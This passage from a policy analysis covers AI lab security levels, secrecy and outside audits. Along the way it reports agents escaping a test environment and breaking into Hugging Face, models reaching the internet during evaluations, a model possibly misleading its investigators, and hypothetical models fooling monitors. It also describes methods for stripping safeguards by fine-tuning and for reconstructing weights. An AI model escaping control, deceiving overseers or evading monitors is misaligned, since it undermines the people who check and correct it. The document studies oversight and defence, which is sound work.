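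Hendrycks and colleagues want weights kept from terrorists and other rogue actors, so their argument is not an objection to SL3. It is at most a weak objection to SL4, which by definition a top state can still breach if it tries hard enough. It does count against a sudden, secret move to SL5 for a project that other states believe is meant to dominate them.

### The cost of going first

A lab that decides on strong security faces a more immediate difficulty, which is that its competitors may not follow. Its researchers wait for approvals and work with fewer tools while theirs don't, and the public gets surprisingly little in return. Suppose three labs have equally good models and a thief has a 50% chance of stealing each one. The thief gets at least one of them with probability

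1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

If one lab cuts its own risk of theft to 5%, the chance of a theft from at least one of the three labs falls only to about 76%, because the thief can still target the other two. If all three labs make the same cut, it falls to 14%. A lab that acts alone therefore bears the full burden of its security but achieves only a small part of the benefit.

Google DeepMind has drawn this conclusion in its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The company recommends its security levels to the whole industry, arguing that they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt similar ones. It also says its own adoption may depend on whether the others do. The reasoning is sound, but it gives each company an excuse to wait for the rest. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

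Aschenbrenner describes the labs' reluctance to tighten security as a tragedy of the commons, in which a 10% slowdown is bad for any one company that accepts it but well worth it for the United States if every American lab does. He overstates the risk when he writes as if everything would otherwise leak at once, since a thief needs time to steal a model and put it to use. If security keeps the lead at seven months instead of two, it gains five months, and a 10% slowdown would take more than four years to use them up. A slowdown of a third would use them up in 15 months. Security might slow the labs that much if it reduced their speed by the same share that Ladish guesses it would take of their budgets.

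## Does security slow safety research or serve as a pretext for closing it?

How much strong security slows a lab down depends largely on what the lab is protecting. Protecting model weights mostly means restricting access to a few servers, but to protect algorithmic insights, a lab has to regulate how its researchers work.

### Working at the top levels

RAND's 2026 report on insights describes those working conditions level by level. At ISL2, a lab shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it, which adds little burden. At ISL3, it divides its research into formal compartments, each with its own member list and nondisclosure agreement. It also bans personal devices for research and uses software to detect unusual employee behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to start noticing the restrictions at this level.

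ISL4 affects researchers' private lives as well as their work. The lab reviews their publications, sets rules for their social media, limits their foreign travel and requires them to report certain relationships. They may work remotely only from approved, fixed locations, and the lab screens them when they leave a secure workspace. The lab also bans coding assistants that run on outside computers. It requires people to take holidays, partly because irregularities tend to surface when somebody else does their job.

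At ISL5, the most sensitive insights stay in hardened buildings with no connection to outside networks. Only people with a government clearance or something similar may work on them, never remotely, and the lab may have to provide living quarters on site. Nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments. Suppose a researcher at Larkfield suspects that a colleague's training method explains a strange result in her own work. Today she can ask him at lunch. If they belonged to different top compartments, she couldn't ask, and no third person would be allowed to know both the method and the result. Physicists in nuclear weapons programmes have long worked under similar rules.

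All these rules protect insights, so a lab that wanted strong protection only for its weights could avoid most of them.

The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND consulted twenty specialists in AI research, AI safety, and hardware and software security, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, and followed up with interviews. The specialists rated how feasible each kind of attack was and how well a lab could defend against it, and RAND used the gaps between the two ratings to adjust the levels. These ratings can't show how many months of research a lab loses by compartmentalising its work.

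The experts mostly agreed that the top security levels would be expensive and that the threat was real, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption. Most of those with an intelligence background thought soundproofed and shielded rooms were essential for protecting against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that such rooms were worth the money.

### Would safety research suffer more?

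Some safety researchers fear that strict security would slow their work more than it slowed the work of making models more capable. Nobody has a general theory of how advanced models come to behave as they do, so much safety research consists of experiments on the best model available. Researchers train it in different ways, try to make it misbehave and test whether a monitor notices. For this, many people need broad access to the very model that the lab most wants to lock away. (Outside evaluators, whom labs trust less, face the same barrier.)

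Interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model, is especially exposed. Suppose Larkfield's model has 100 layers, and for every token each layer produces 10,000 numbers that take up two bytes apiece. Recording them all for a text of a million tokens produces

100 × 10,000 × 2 × 1,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes.

Under the cap on outgoing data in the earlier example, moving the recording off the servers would take 23 days, as long as moving the weights, and would set off an alarm meant to catch thieves.

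Whether safety research suffers more than capability research depends on how much of each needs restricted access. If a share a of the work takes k times as long under the new rules, the whole runs at

1 / (1 − a + ak)

of its old speed. Suppose restricted tasks take twice as long and make up 80% of safety work but only 40% of capability work. Safety research then runs at 56% of its old speed and capability research at 71%. A year's worth of capability progress now takes nearly 17 months, during which the safety team gets through only about nine months' worth of work at its old pace. If rivals carry on at full speed, Larkfield may not have 17 months, and in 12 months its safety team gets through less than seven months' worth.

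With the two shares reversed, the safety team would get through about 15 months' worth of work for each year's worth of capability progress. The reversal is plausible because capability researchers also need the newest model, to train it further and to write their code. Rules that protect insights fall heavily on them too, because they develop the training methods that rivals want. Weight security, however, is harder on people who need to look inside the model or retrain it, many of whom work on safety. Compartments could still harm safety work by keeping the safety team from learning how the model was trained. The team would need to know, for example, if training had accidentally rewarded the model for hiding its mistakes.

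A good interface would remove much of the difficulty. Larkfield could let researchers send experiments to the isolated servers, run them next to the weights and export only the results. The interpretability researcher would analyse her 2 terabytes there and export a chart of a few kilobytes.

Someone has to build such an interface first, though, and exploratory research often needs something its designers didn't foresee. For production models at SL5, RAND's 2024 report called for new hardware that would guard the weights behind an interface specialised for AI. An interface also doesn't prevent tampering. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which training a model on ten examples through OpenAI's ordinary paid interface compromised its safeguards, at a cost of less than $0.20. Larkfield would therefore have to check what its researchers trained the model to do, even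 if none of them ever accessed the weights file.

The harm to safety research is a serious objection to ISL4 and ISL5, and to any lab restricting access to its weights before it has built the tools for studying them. It is a weak objection to SL3, which most labs have not yet met. Even some people who expect a severe slowdown think labs should accept it, because the models could be so dangerous in the wrong hands.

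### How the labs stopped publishing

Leading AI labs used to publish their methods routinely. OpenAI's founders promised in 2015 to encourage their researchers to publish, but in its 2018 charter the company predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce how much it published. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories, but withheld the largest version, citing the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam. It released the model in stages, ending with the full version in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI described GPT-2's design from the start, so it mainly withheld the weights, the training code and the data.

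In 2020, OpenAI still published GPT-3's size, design and mixture of training data, but it sold access to the model instead of releasing the weights. It explained that it needed revenue, that few others could run such a large model, and that selling access made it easier to respond to misuse. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, design, hardware, data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important.

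Google also became more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Google researchers had published the transformer paper in 2017, but one DeepMind researcher told the newspaper that they couldn't imagine the company publishing such a paper now. Other developers were more open. DeepSeek described its training methods for R1 in January 2025, and that August OpenAI released the weights of its two gpt-oss models, though it disclosed much less about how it had trained them. Anthropic continued the trend towards secrecy when it removed evidence from METR's 2026 assessment to avoid helping other developers.

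One way to separate commercial from security reasons for secrecy is to ask who would become more dangerous with the information. Knowing the size of GPT-4 might have helped a competitor, but it wouldn't have helped a fraudster, who could neither train such a model nor obtain its weights. A fraudster could, however, have used GPT-2's weights on a rented computer.

A lab's safety and commercial reasons for secrecy merge when it fears another AI developer. If it thinks its rivals are reckless, it has a safety reason to hide its training methods from them, and the same secrecy protects its revenue. Whether the public also benefits depends on who ought to lead and whether it is good for AI to improve everywhere at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it "highly contested" whether to spread such broad improvements or control access to them, so a lab that keeps them secret in the name of security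 is taking a side in that dispute.

Secrecy about methods can also make other labs' models less safe. RAND uses reinforcement learning from human feedback as its example of an insight worth stealing, but the technique also became a standard way to make language models behave as their developers intend. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published its core in 2017. A rule against publishing anything that helps competitors would have kept the technique inside those two companies.

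### What obscurity can protect

Security researchers distrusted secrecy long before modern computers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military ciphers, argued that a good cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy steals it. Only the key, a piece of information that the users can change, has to stay secret. An army that loses a key can choose another, but if it relied on keeping the method secret, it has to replace the whole system once the method leaks.

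Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply this tradition to AI. They grant that hiding the design of an already well-built system can make it harder to attack. But they argue that designers who rely on secrecy feel safer than they are, and that outsiders can't point out their mistakes. They don't ask companies to disclose everything. They describe coordinated disclosure, the usual compromise for software flaws, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after a delay that leaves time for repairs.

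Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, turned the argument into a game. Each hacker chooses a system in which to look for flaws. Looking costs nothing in an open system and something in a closed one. Good hackers report what they find, and bad hackers exploit it. Among n hackers examining the same system, hacker i finds the flaw first with probability

w(sᵢ) / (w(s₁) + … + w(sₙ)),

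where s is a hacker's skill and w a weight that grows with skill. Bad hackers usually gain more from a flaw. If one in Larkfield's closed system is worth 2 to a good hacker and 10 to a bad one, and looking for it costs 4, only the bad hacker will bother. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, bad ones are more likely to be first to a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The result holds whenever no hacker could do better by changing plans. It assumes, among other things, that examining an open system is free for at least some good hackers.

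The game describes a lab's defences and safeguards quite well. Larkfield could publish how it limits outgoing data and how its filters work, then pay outsiders to look for holes, as OpenAI did in the programme through which Hacktron broke in. Some secrecy may still be useful. The older paper *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* argues that obscurity helps against a first attack and against attackers who don't learn from earlier attempts. A thief needs to steal the weights only once, so Larkfield might reasonably hide where its alarms are, provided they would also work against a thief who knew their locations.

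The analogy to Kerckhoffs's principle fails for the weights themselves, because they are closer to his key than to his method, and he wanted the key hidden. A lab also can't disable a stolen copy by changing its own weights after a leak. His principle doesn't count against keeping a training recipe secret either, because the recipe is part of what the security protects. Park and Park complain that AI companies use arguments about obscurity to justify secrecy about their models, but their proof concerns flaws that somebody can repair, and a stolen model's dangerous abilities are not that kind of flaw.

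### Does restriction move risk out of sight?

Gomes opposes closure for a different reason. He argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative sends people to places where nobody can watch them. He is writing about open-weight models, which countries depend on when they can't train their own. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. He prefers to keep weights available and build checks into the chips that run them.

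This evidence shows that people evade restrictions. Whether restrictions backfire depends on two further numbers. Suppose a share d of the restricted activity moves out of sight, and each hidden use is r times as dangerous as a visible one. Restriction makes things worse only if

d × r > 1.

If a quarter of the activity goes underground and becomes three times as dangerous, while the rest stops, the total danger still falls by a quarter. Neither the smuggling case nor the survey shows how much activity would go underground or how much more dangerous it would become. They also have little to do with frontier weights, since an employee can paste text into a banned chatbot but can't download a model that Larkfield has never released. Gomes is right that customers can strip the safeguards from some closed models by training them further, but the owner can inspect the training data and cut the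 customer off. As he acknowledges, checks in new chips do nothing about the older chips already in use.

His argument works better for a lab's own staff. If Larkfield bans outside coding assistants and its approved one is poor, some researchers will describe their problem to a public chatbot on their phones at home, and the insight will leak through a channel the lab doesn't monitor. Giving researchers good tools inside the secure network is therefore partly a security measure.

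### The hidden encryption weaknesses

The labs' 2026 discoveries about encryption are a hard case because openness and secrecy could each expose the public to attack. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries" affecting some encryption now in use. So the companies had told the government and were withholding the details from everyone else. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes a separate NSA notice urging operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. The NSA did not specify which systems were affected. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, who called such a warning "quite rare".

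Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards, which rest on different mathematics.

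VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the private talks had been going on since the summer. The administration asked the labs to pause AI-enabled encryption research, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether every lab complied. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the NSA is now considering tighter restrictions.

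There is a good case for withholding the methods, because banks, websites and governments can't all replace their encryption in a week, and a published attack would help anyone with enough computers until they do. Withholding them looks like coordinated disclosure on an unusually large scale. Anthropic also doesn't keep all of its cryptography research secret. On 30 November it published work on lattices, the mathematics behind the newer standards. Outside experts judged the work interesting but no threat to encryption in use.

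The case for hiding which systems are affected is weaker. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the government named no algorithm and that the experts who know are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. Others had to guess, including Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library. He inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web. If he is right, a foreign intelligence service could have worked it out just as quickly, while ordinary administrators still didn't know what to replace first. Soghoian worries that panicked, rushed upgrades will bring down important systems. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings also unsettled markets.

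The secret may not last long either. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third probably can. If the discoveries were made in the summer and rival developers are six to eight months behind, a rival could repeat the work in the first half of 2027. That is also when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer encryption, and many other organisations will probably take longer. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

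The requested pause also shows that weak security can lead to research being stopped. Officials who worry that China will steal a result have a reason to keep the lab from looking for it. If labs could protect their insights better, officials would have less reason to stop the research, and researchers could keep finding flaws while defenders still had time to fix them.

### Telling a reason from a pretext

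Outsiders can't observe a lab's motives, but they can examine the terms of its secrecy. A rule that serves security should name the asset it protects and the attacker it has in mind. It should expire, or at least have a date for review. It should also apply to facts that flatter the company as strictly as to facts that embarrass it. The four cases compare like this:

| What the lab withheld | Asset and attacker named? | Expiry? | Same rule for flattering facts? |
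| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2's largest version (2019) | Yes: the weights, from spammers and propagandists | Yes: released after nine months | Largely: OpenAI published weak results as well as good ones |
| GPT-4's design and training (2023) | Partly: competitors, but no particular attacker for the safety reason | No date given | Largely: OpenAI reported failures as well as exam scores |
| Google DeepMind's "strategic" papers (2025) | Competitors only | Yes: six months | Doubtful: staff told the Financial Times that papers casting Google's models in a bad light met resistance |
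| Encryption weaknesses (2026) | Yes: the methods, from anyone who could use them before systems change | No date given, though the move to new encryption suggests one | Yes, for months: the companies kept quiet about a spectacular result |

The companies' security rationale in the encryption case is fairly credible, mainly because they gave up months of publicity. Tying the publication date to the move to new encryption would make it more credible.

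A rule with a real security purpose can fail one of these tests. A lab shouldn't set a date for publishing the weights of a model that will still be dangerous then, so regular review has to be enough in place of a date. A rule that uses security as a pretext can also pass, since any lab can name China as the attacker, so it is worth asking what the information would let the attacker do that it couldn't do before.

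Suppose a safety researcher at an AI lab finds that the company's model can fool the monitor that checks its work, and the publication reviewers block her paper on security grounds. Their concern may be valid, since the paper could teach others how to get past the monitor. But the lab could announce the finding without explaining the method, send the full paper to safety teams at other labs, and publish the rest once it has repaired the monitor. If it does none of these and keeps advertising the monitor as reliable, the reviewers are probably protecting the company's reputation.

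## Can auditors, evaluators and regulators see inside a hardened lab?

A lab that can't safely publish a finding can still show it to outsiders who agree to keep the details secret. Financial auditors work this way, reading a company's confidential books and publishing only an opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same for the leading AI companies. An auditor could, for example, have read the caveats that Anthropic blacked out of its list of protections in August and reported whether the protections were adequate. This requires external access, meaning permission to see, run and ask about things the lab hides from everyone else, and every kind of access could also let those things leak.

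### What each kind of access shows and exposes

| Access | What an outsider can establish | What it exposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Querying the model | That it has a dangerous ability or misbehaves, if someone thinks of the right prompt | Answers that a rival could use for distillation |
| Seeing its reasoning | Whether it recognised a test, or planned something its answer leaves out | Better material for distillation than the answers alone |
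| Fine-tuning it (training it a little further) | Whether abilities that safety training suppressed come back | A version of the model without safeguards |
| Inspecting its internals | Whether it holds information or follows steps that its answers don't reveal | Possibly the weights themselves |
| Reading documents | How the lab trained, tested and approved the model | Algorithmic insights, and weak points in the lab's defences |
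| Interviewing staff | Whether people follow the written procedures | Anything the staff know, including things nobody asked about |

Querying is the easiest access to grant, but it gives the weakest assurance. If an auditor sends a model n typical prompts and finds every answer acceptable, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate for such prompts is below roughly

3 / n.

If a model answers 30,000 test prompts without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is one in 10,000 prompts. At that rate, a model that handled 100 million similar prompts a day could still fail 10,000 times a day. The limit doesn't apply to unusual prompts, such as a phrase that triggers a backdoor.

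*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which means sending prompts and reading the answers. As far as the public knew, developers had until then mostly given outside auditors of leading models only this kind of access. White-box access adds the weights, the calculations inside the model and the ability to fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access includes documents, training data and the lab's own test results.

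With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. An auditor can also look for evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With query access alone, the auditor has to collect examples and judge them, but with access to the internals, the auditor can test whether the numbers inside the model differ at all between conservative and liberal users. If they don't, the model can hardly be adapting to users' politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect. Fine-tuning has a more practical use, because it can reveal what the model could do for a thief who removed its safety training.

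*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because it shows how the real system would behave in use and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since the minimum may not be enough to answer harder questions. An auditor can mostly rely on querying a model with its safeguards off to learn whether it can help someone hack a bank, but probably needs the internals and the training records to find a secret loyalty.

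Unfortunately, a model's internals can also give away its weights. Much of the work inside a language model consists of multiplying a list of numbers x by a table of weights W to get a new list y:

y = Wx.

If the lists contain 10,000 numbers each, W contains 100 million weights. An auditor who recorded x and y for 10,000 suitably varied tokens, about as many as in a long magazine article, could solve for nearly all of W, apart from rounding errors. Casper and colleagues warn about this kind of reconstruction. They suggest letting labs object to particular requests, with a process for resolving disputes.

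### Letting auditors in without letting the weights out

The simplest solution is for the lab to bring auditors to its premises, give them its own monitored computers and check what they take away. Casper and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Companies planning a merger use a similar arrangement called a clean team, whose members see the other company's confidential data but take no part in decisions where that data would give them an unfair advantage. Nondisclosure agreements and liability for leaks give auditors a further reason to be careful.

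Vetted auditors may be no more likely to leak than the lab's own staff. Casper and colleagues think employees could even be the greater risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them. But a well-secured lab has more reason to worry about auditors than a leaky one, because fewer people already have access. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking something serious in a year. In a lab where 500 people have access, adding five auditors raises the total risk only from 39.4% to 39.7%. If the lab has cut that number to ten, the same five auditors raise the risk from 1.0% to 1.5%.

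Auditors can also use the kind of interface that would let safety researchers run experiments on isolated weights. In one version, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data that they can examine freely, and the lab then runs the tests on the real model and data. This lets auditors use most white-box methods without being able to copy the weights. However, Casper and colleagues considered it an unsolved research problem to design an interface that is both flexible and secure enough.

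Auditors have secrets too. If Larkfield can read an auditor's questions about biological weapons, it can train its next model to give harmless answers to exactly those questions. A trusted execution environment, which is hardware that keeps data sealed while computing on it, can protect both sides:

1. The chip encrypts a section of its memory so that even the owner of the computer can't read it.
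2. It signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded, and the lab and the auditor check that this is the program they agreed on.
3. The lab sends in the encrypted weights and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as a score.

OpenMined, which develops software for computing on private data, has tested such a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials had covered only small models that weren't in production. Sealed hardware can also have flaws, and in 2018 researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's version. The signed statement proves which program ran, but not that the lab supplied the model its customers or researchers use. To check that, someone would have to compare a fingerprint of the tested weights with fingerprints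 of the weights on the lab's other servers.

The method works better for a fixed list of questions than for an open investigation, in which auditors decide what to look at next after seeing the first results.

### One audit from invitation to publication

An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how much a lab can influence an audit even when it cooperates. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident and the terms on which outsiders examined it.

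1. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and could have chosen other investigators. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.
2. OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. Earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans for repairs were out of scope.
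3. Three investigators went to OpenAI's premises for what was originally a two-day visit. After they pointed out gaps in the evidence, OpenAI invited them back twice, making six days in total.
4. OpenAI selected and supplied the records. It first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of what the agents had done and thought, and on the last visit a broader set of 1,196.
5. The investigators had too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. OpenAI decided how fast they could use it, and eventually raised the limit tenfold.
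6. OpenAI reviewed the draft and could remove any non-public information. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company had contained over 100. METR also made changes to emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments.
7. METR published on 26 August. It stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

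OpenAI therefore had some control at every stage, though security doesn't explain all of it. The limit on verbatim reasoning protects material that a rival could use for distillation, but the choice of dates doesn't obviously protect a secret. OpenAI may have wanted to keep the investigation manageable while its own was still running, but the choice could equally have kept the most embarrassing events out of view.

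METR did check OpenAI's selection of records, by taking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board they had used. The check depended on the message records being complete, and OpenAI had supplied those too.

Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a forum post of the METR report, thought the investigation far too limited. One objected especially to analysing the attack with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in it. Another replied that OpenAI had at least let the investigators return twice for more evidence. The objection to the model is a good one, since METR itself wrote that it couldn't rule out that the model had misled it. But people could not have read so many transcripts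 in six days.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also brought in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, to validate key findings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for outside investigators to also be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

### What outsiders get in practice

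Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators still had the same access as an ordinary user. Government institutes were among the few that had more. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test some models before release, and in a few cases have seen the models' reasoning or internal documents. Governments can't easily do all the auditing, because they struggle to hire enough experts and to keep up with new models.

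Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR unusually broad access. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company let METR test its most capable internal models and see their raw reasoning, and told METR how the company used and monitored AI internally. None had a right to approve the published report, but each could withdraw without the public finding out, and could remove or anonymise its own confidential information. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't fully defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

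An evaluator that needs an invitation next year has a reason to be polite this year. Brundage and colleagues therefore want rules on who pays auditors, waiting periods before people move between labs and audit firms, and an outside body to supervise the auditors. They also want reports to state how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Main access | What the audit can't rule out | Rough cost |
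| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks of testing one system, with visible reasoning and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months of work, with some view of the internals, samples of records and interviews across teams | Hidden training runs and skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years of work, with full access to every model and the right to examine anything | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
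| AAL-4 | Continuous checks on hardware and records, with unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't feasible when they wrote, but they thought AAL-3 might be in early 2027 if companies and funders invested quickly.

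The limits of AAL-2 come partly from sampling. Suppose Larkfield made 200 decisions about training and releasing models last year and broke its own rules in five of them. An auditor who examines 20 at random has a 41% chance of finding at least one breach. Examining 40 raises the chance to about 68%. If Larkfield leaves the five decisions off the list the auditor samples from, the auditor won't find them however large the sample is.

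European law offers access that depends less on a lab's goodwill. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about the most capable general-purpose models, evaluate them itself and appoint independent experts to help. Companies can sign the Act's Code of Practice to show that they comply. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. They must also protect their models against disloyal insiders and non-state outside attackers, a level of security roughly equal to SL3. Qualified outside evaluators must test their riskiest models, unless a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

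The last exception could matter more as labs tighten security. The Code calls for evaluators to have good information security. A small research group can be secure enough to query a model, but perhaps not to hold documents that a foreign intelligence service wants. A lab with strict requirements could then truthfully report that it had found nobody suitable. Having evaluators work on the lab's premises would help, because they would have less to protect on their own systems.

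Enforcement also takes expertise. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that overseeing AI agents requires deep technical knowledge and costly institutions, which governments currently struggle to provide. The AI Office gets some technical assistance from METR, so the same few specialists may serve both companies and regulators.

American states have relied more on disclosure and investigation. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how these cover internal models, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A subpoena is a legal order to produce evidence, so the state decides what to ask for, though the lab can contest the order in court. But a subpoena usually comes after something has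 gone wrong, and it may move sensitive documents into a government office less secure than the lab.

### Leaks to evaluators and accidents in their tests

The most public clash between security and outside oversight began inside OpenAI. By early October 2026 the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited some reports suggesting that sensitive material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

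OpenAI says an internal investigation found breaches of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a "breach of trust" and denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers dispute this account. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its commercial interests.

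The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't described what the researchers shared, and describing it might disclose the information it wants to protect. If OpenAI's account is correct, contact with evaluators can lead to leaks, but if the researchers are correct, OpenAI used its information rules to punish the kind of conversation that audits need.

Either way, staff will probably be more cautious with future auditors. METR's investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about the Hugging Face incident. An employee who has since seen colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with METR may answer only the exact question, or ask for a lawyer. A lab could reduce that fear by agreeing in writing, before an audit starts, what staff may discuss and who decides in doubtful cases. Staff would still need a separate, protected channel for reporting wrongdoing, because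 the people who approve the agreement may themselves be hiding something.

Labs also have good reason to worry about what happens during outside tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet without permission. All four used test environments built by the same outside partner. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models were running without their normal safeguards and that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One case occurred in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

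Government evaluators have had similar trouble. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that models acted against real targets in the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, and that Anthropic judged its Mythos 5 model's behaviour to be severe. The published accounts of these incidents describe harm done by running models and don't report stolen weights, but the incidents are still a reason to control where outsiders run a model with its safeguards off.

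They are a weak reason to keep outsiders away altogether, since the Hugging Face attack came from a test that OpenAI ran itself. The sensible precaution is to require the same isolation for every dangerous test, whoever runs it. If the lab provides the isolated environment, outside evaluators don't have to build their own, but they depend on the lab to tell them truthfully what is inside it.

### What survives at SL3, SL4 and SL5

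RAND's requirements suggest how each kind of access would change as a lab becomes more secure. The table assumes that the lab protects its insights at the same level as its weights and has built the rooms and interfaces described above.

| Access | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Querying and seeing reasoning | Remote, through a monitored account | Remote for released models; from approved locations for internal ones | Remote for released models; only inside the facility for internal ones |
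| Fine-tuning | Through an interface | Through an interface, with the changed model staying on the lab's servers | On isolated computers, by auditors with a clearance |
| Inspecting internals | Through an interface or on site | On site, with checks on every result that leaves | On isolated computers, with only short summaries leaving |
| Reading documents | On a monitored device | In a reading room | In a reading room, one compartment per auditor |
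| Interviewing staff | Across teams | Across teams, with permission for sensitive subjects | Within one compartment |

All six kinds remain possible at SL3. A lab that refuses to let evaluators see a model's reasoning or internal test results can't plausibly blame SL3, because it could let vetted people use a monitored computer. At SL4, audits are slower and less convenient because auditors may have to travel, work without their usual software and wait for someone to check their results. These arrangements could take up one week of a three-week audit, so contracts would have to allow for longer visits.

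SL5 causes a more serious problem, because compartments prevent auditors from putting the evidence together. Suppose one team of auditors learns that Larkfield's training sometimes rewards a model for fooling an automatic grader. A second team, in another compartment, learns that Larkfield uses the same grader to watch for misbehaviour after release. Neither fact is very alarming by itself, but together they mean Larkfield may have trained its model to fool its monitor, and no auditor could notice.

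Brundage and colleagues list this among the main ways audits go wrong, since safe components can form an unsafe system. AAL-3 requires auditors to have the authority to examine any part of the company, which conflicts with a rule that nobody may belong to more than one top compartment. Larkfield could let each team pass its conclusions to a lead auditor, but in this example the danger lies in a detail that both teams might leave out. It could instead exempt two or three auditors from the rule, but they would then know more of its secrets than almost anyone on its staff, which would make them targets for foreign spies.

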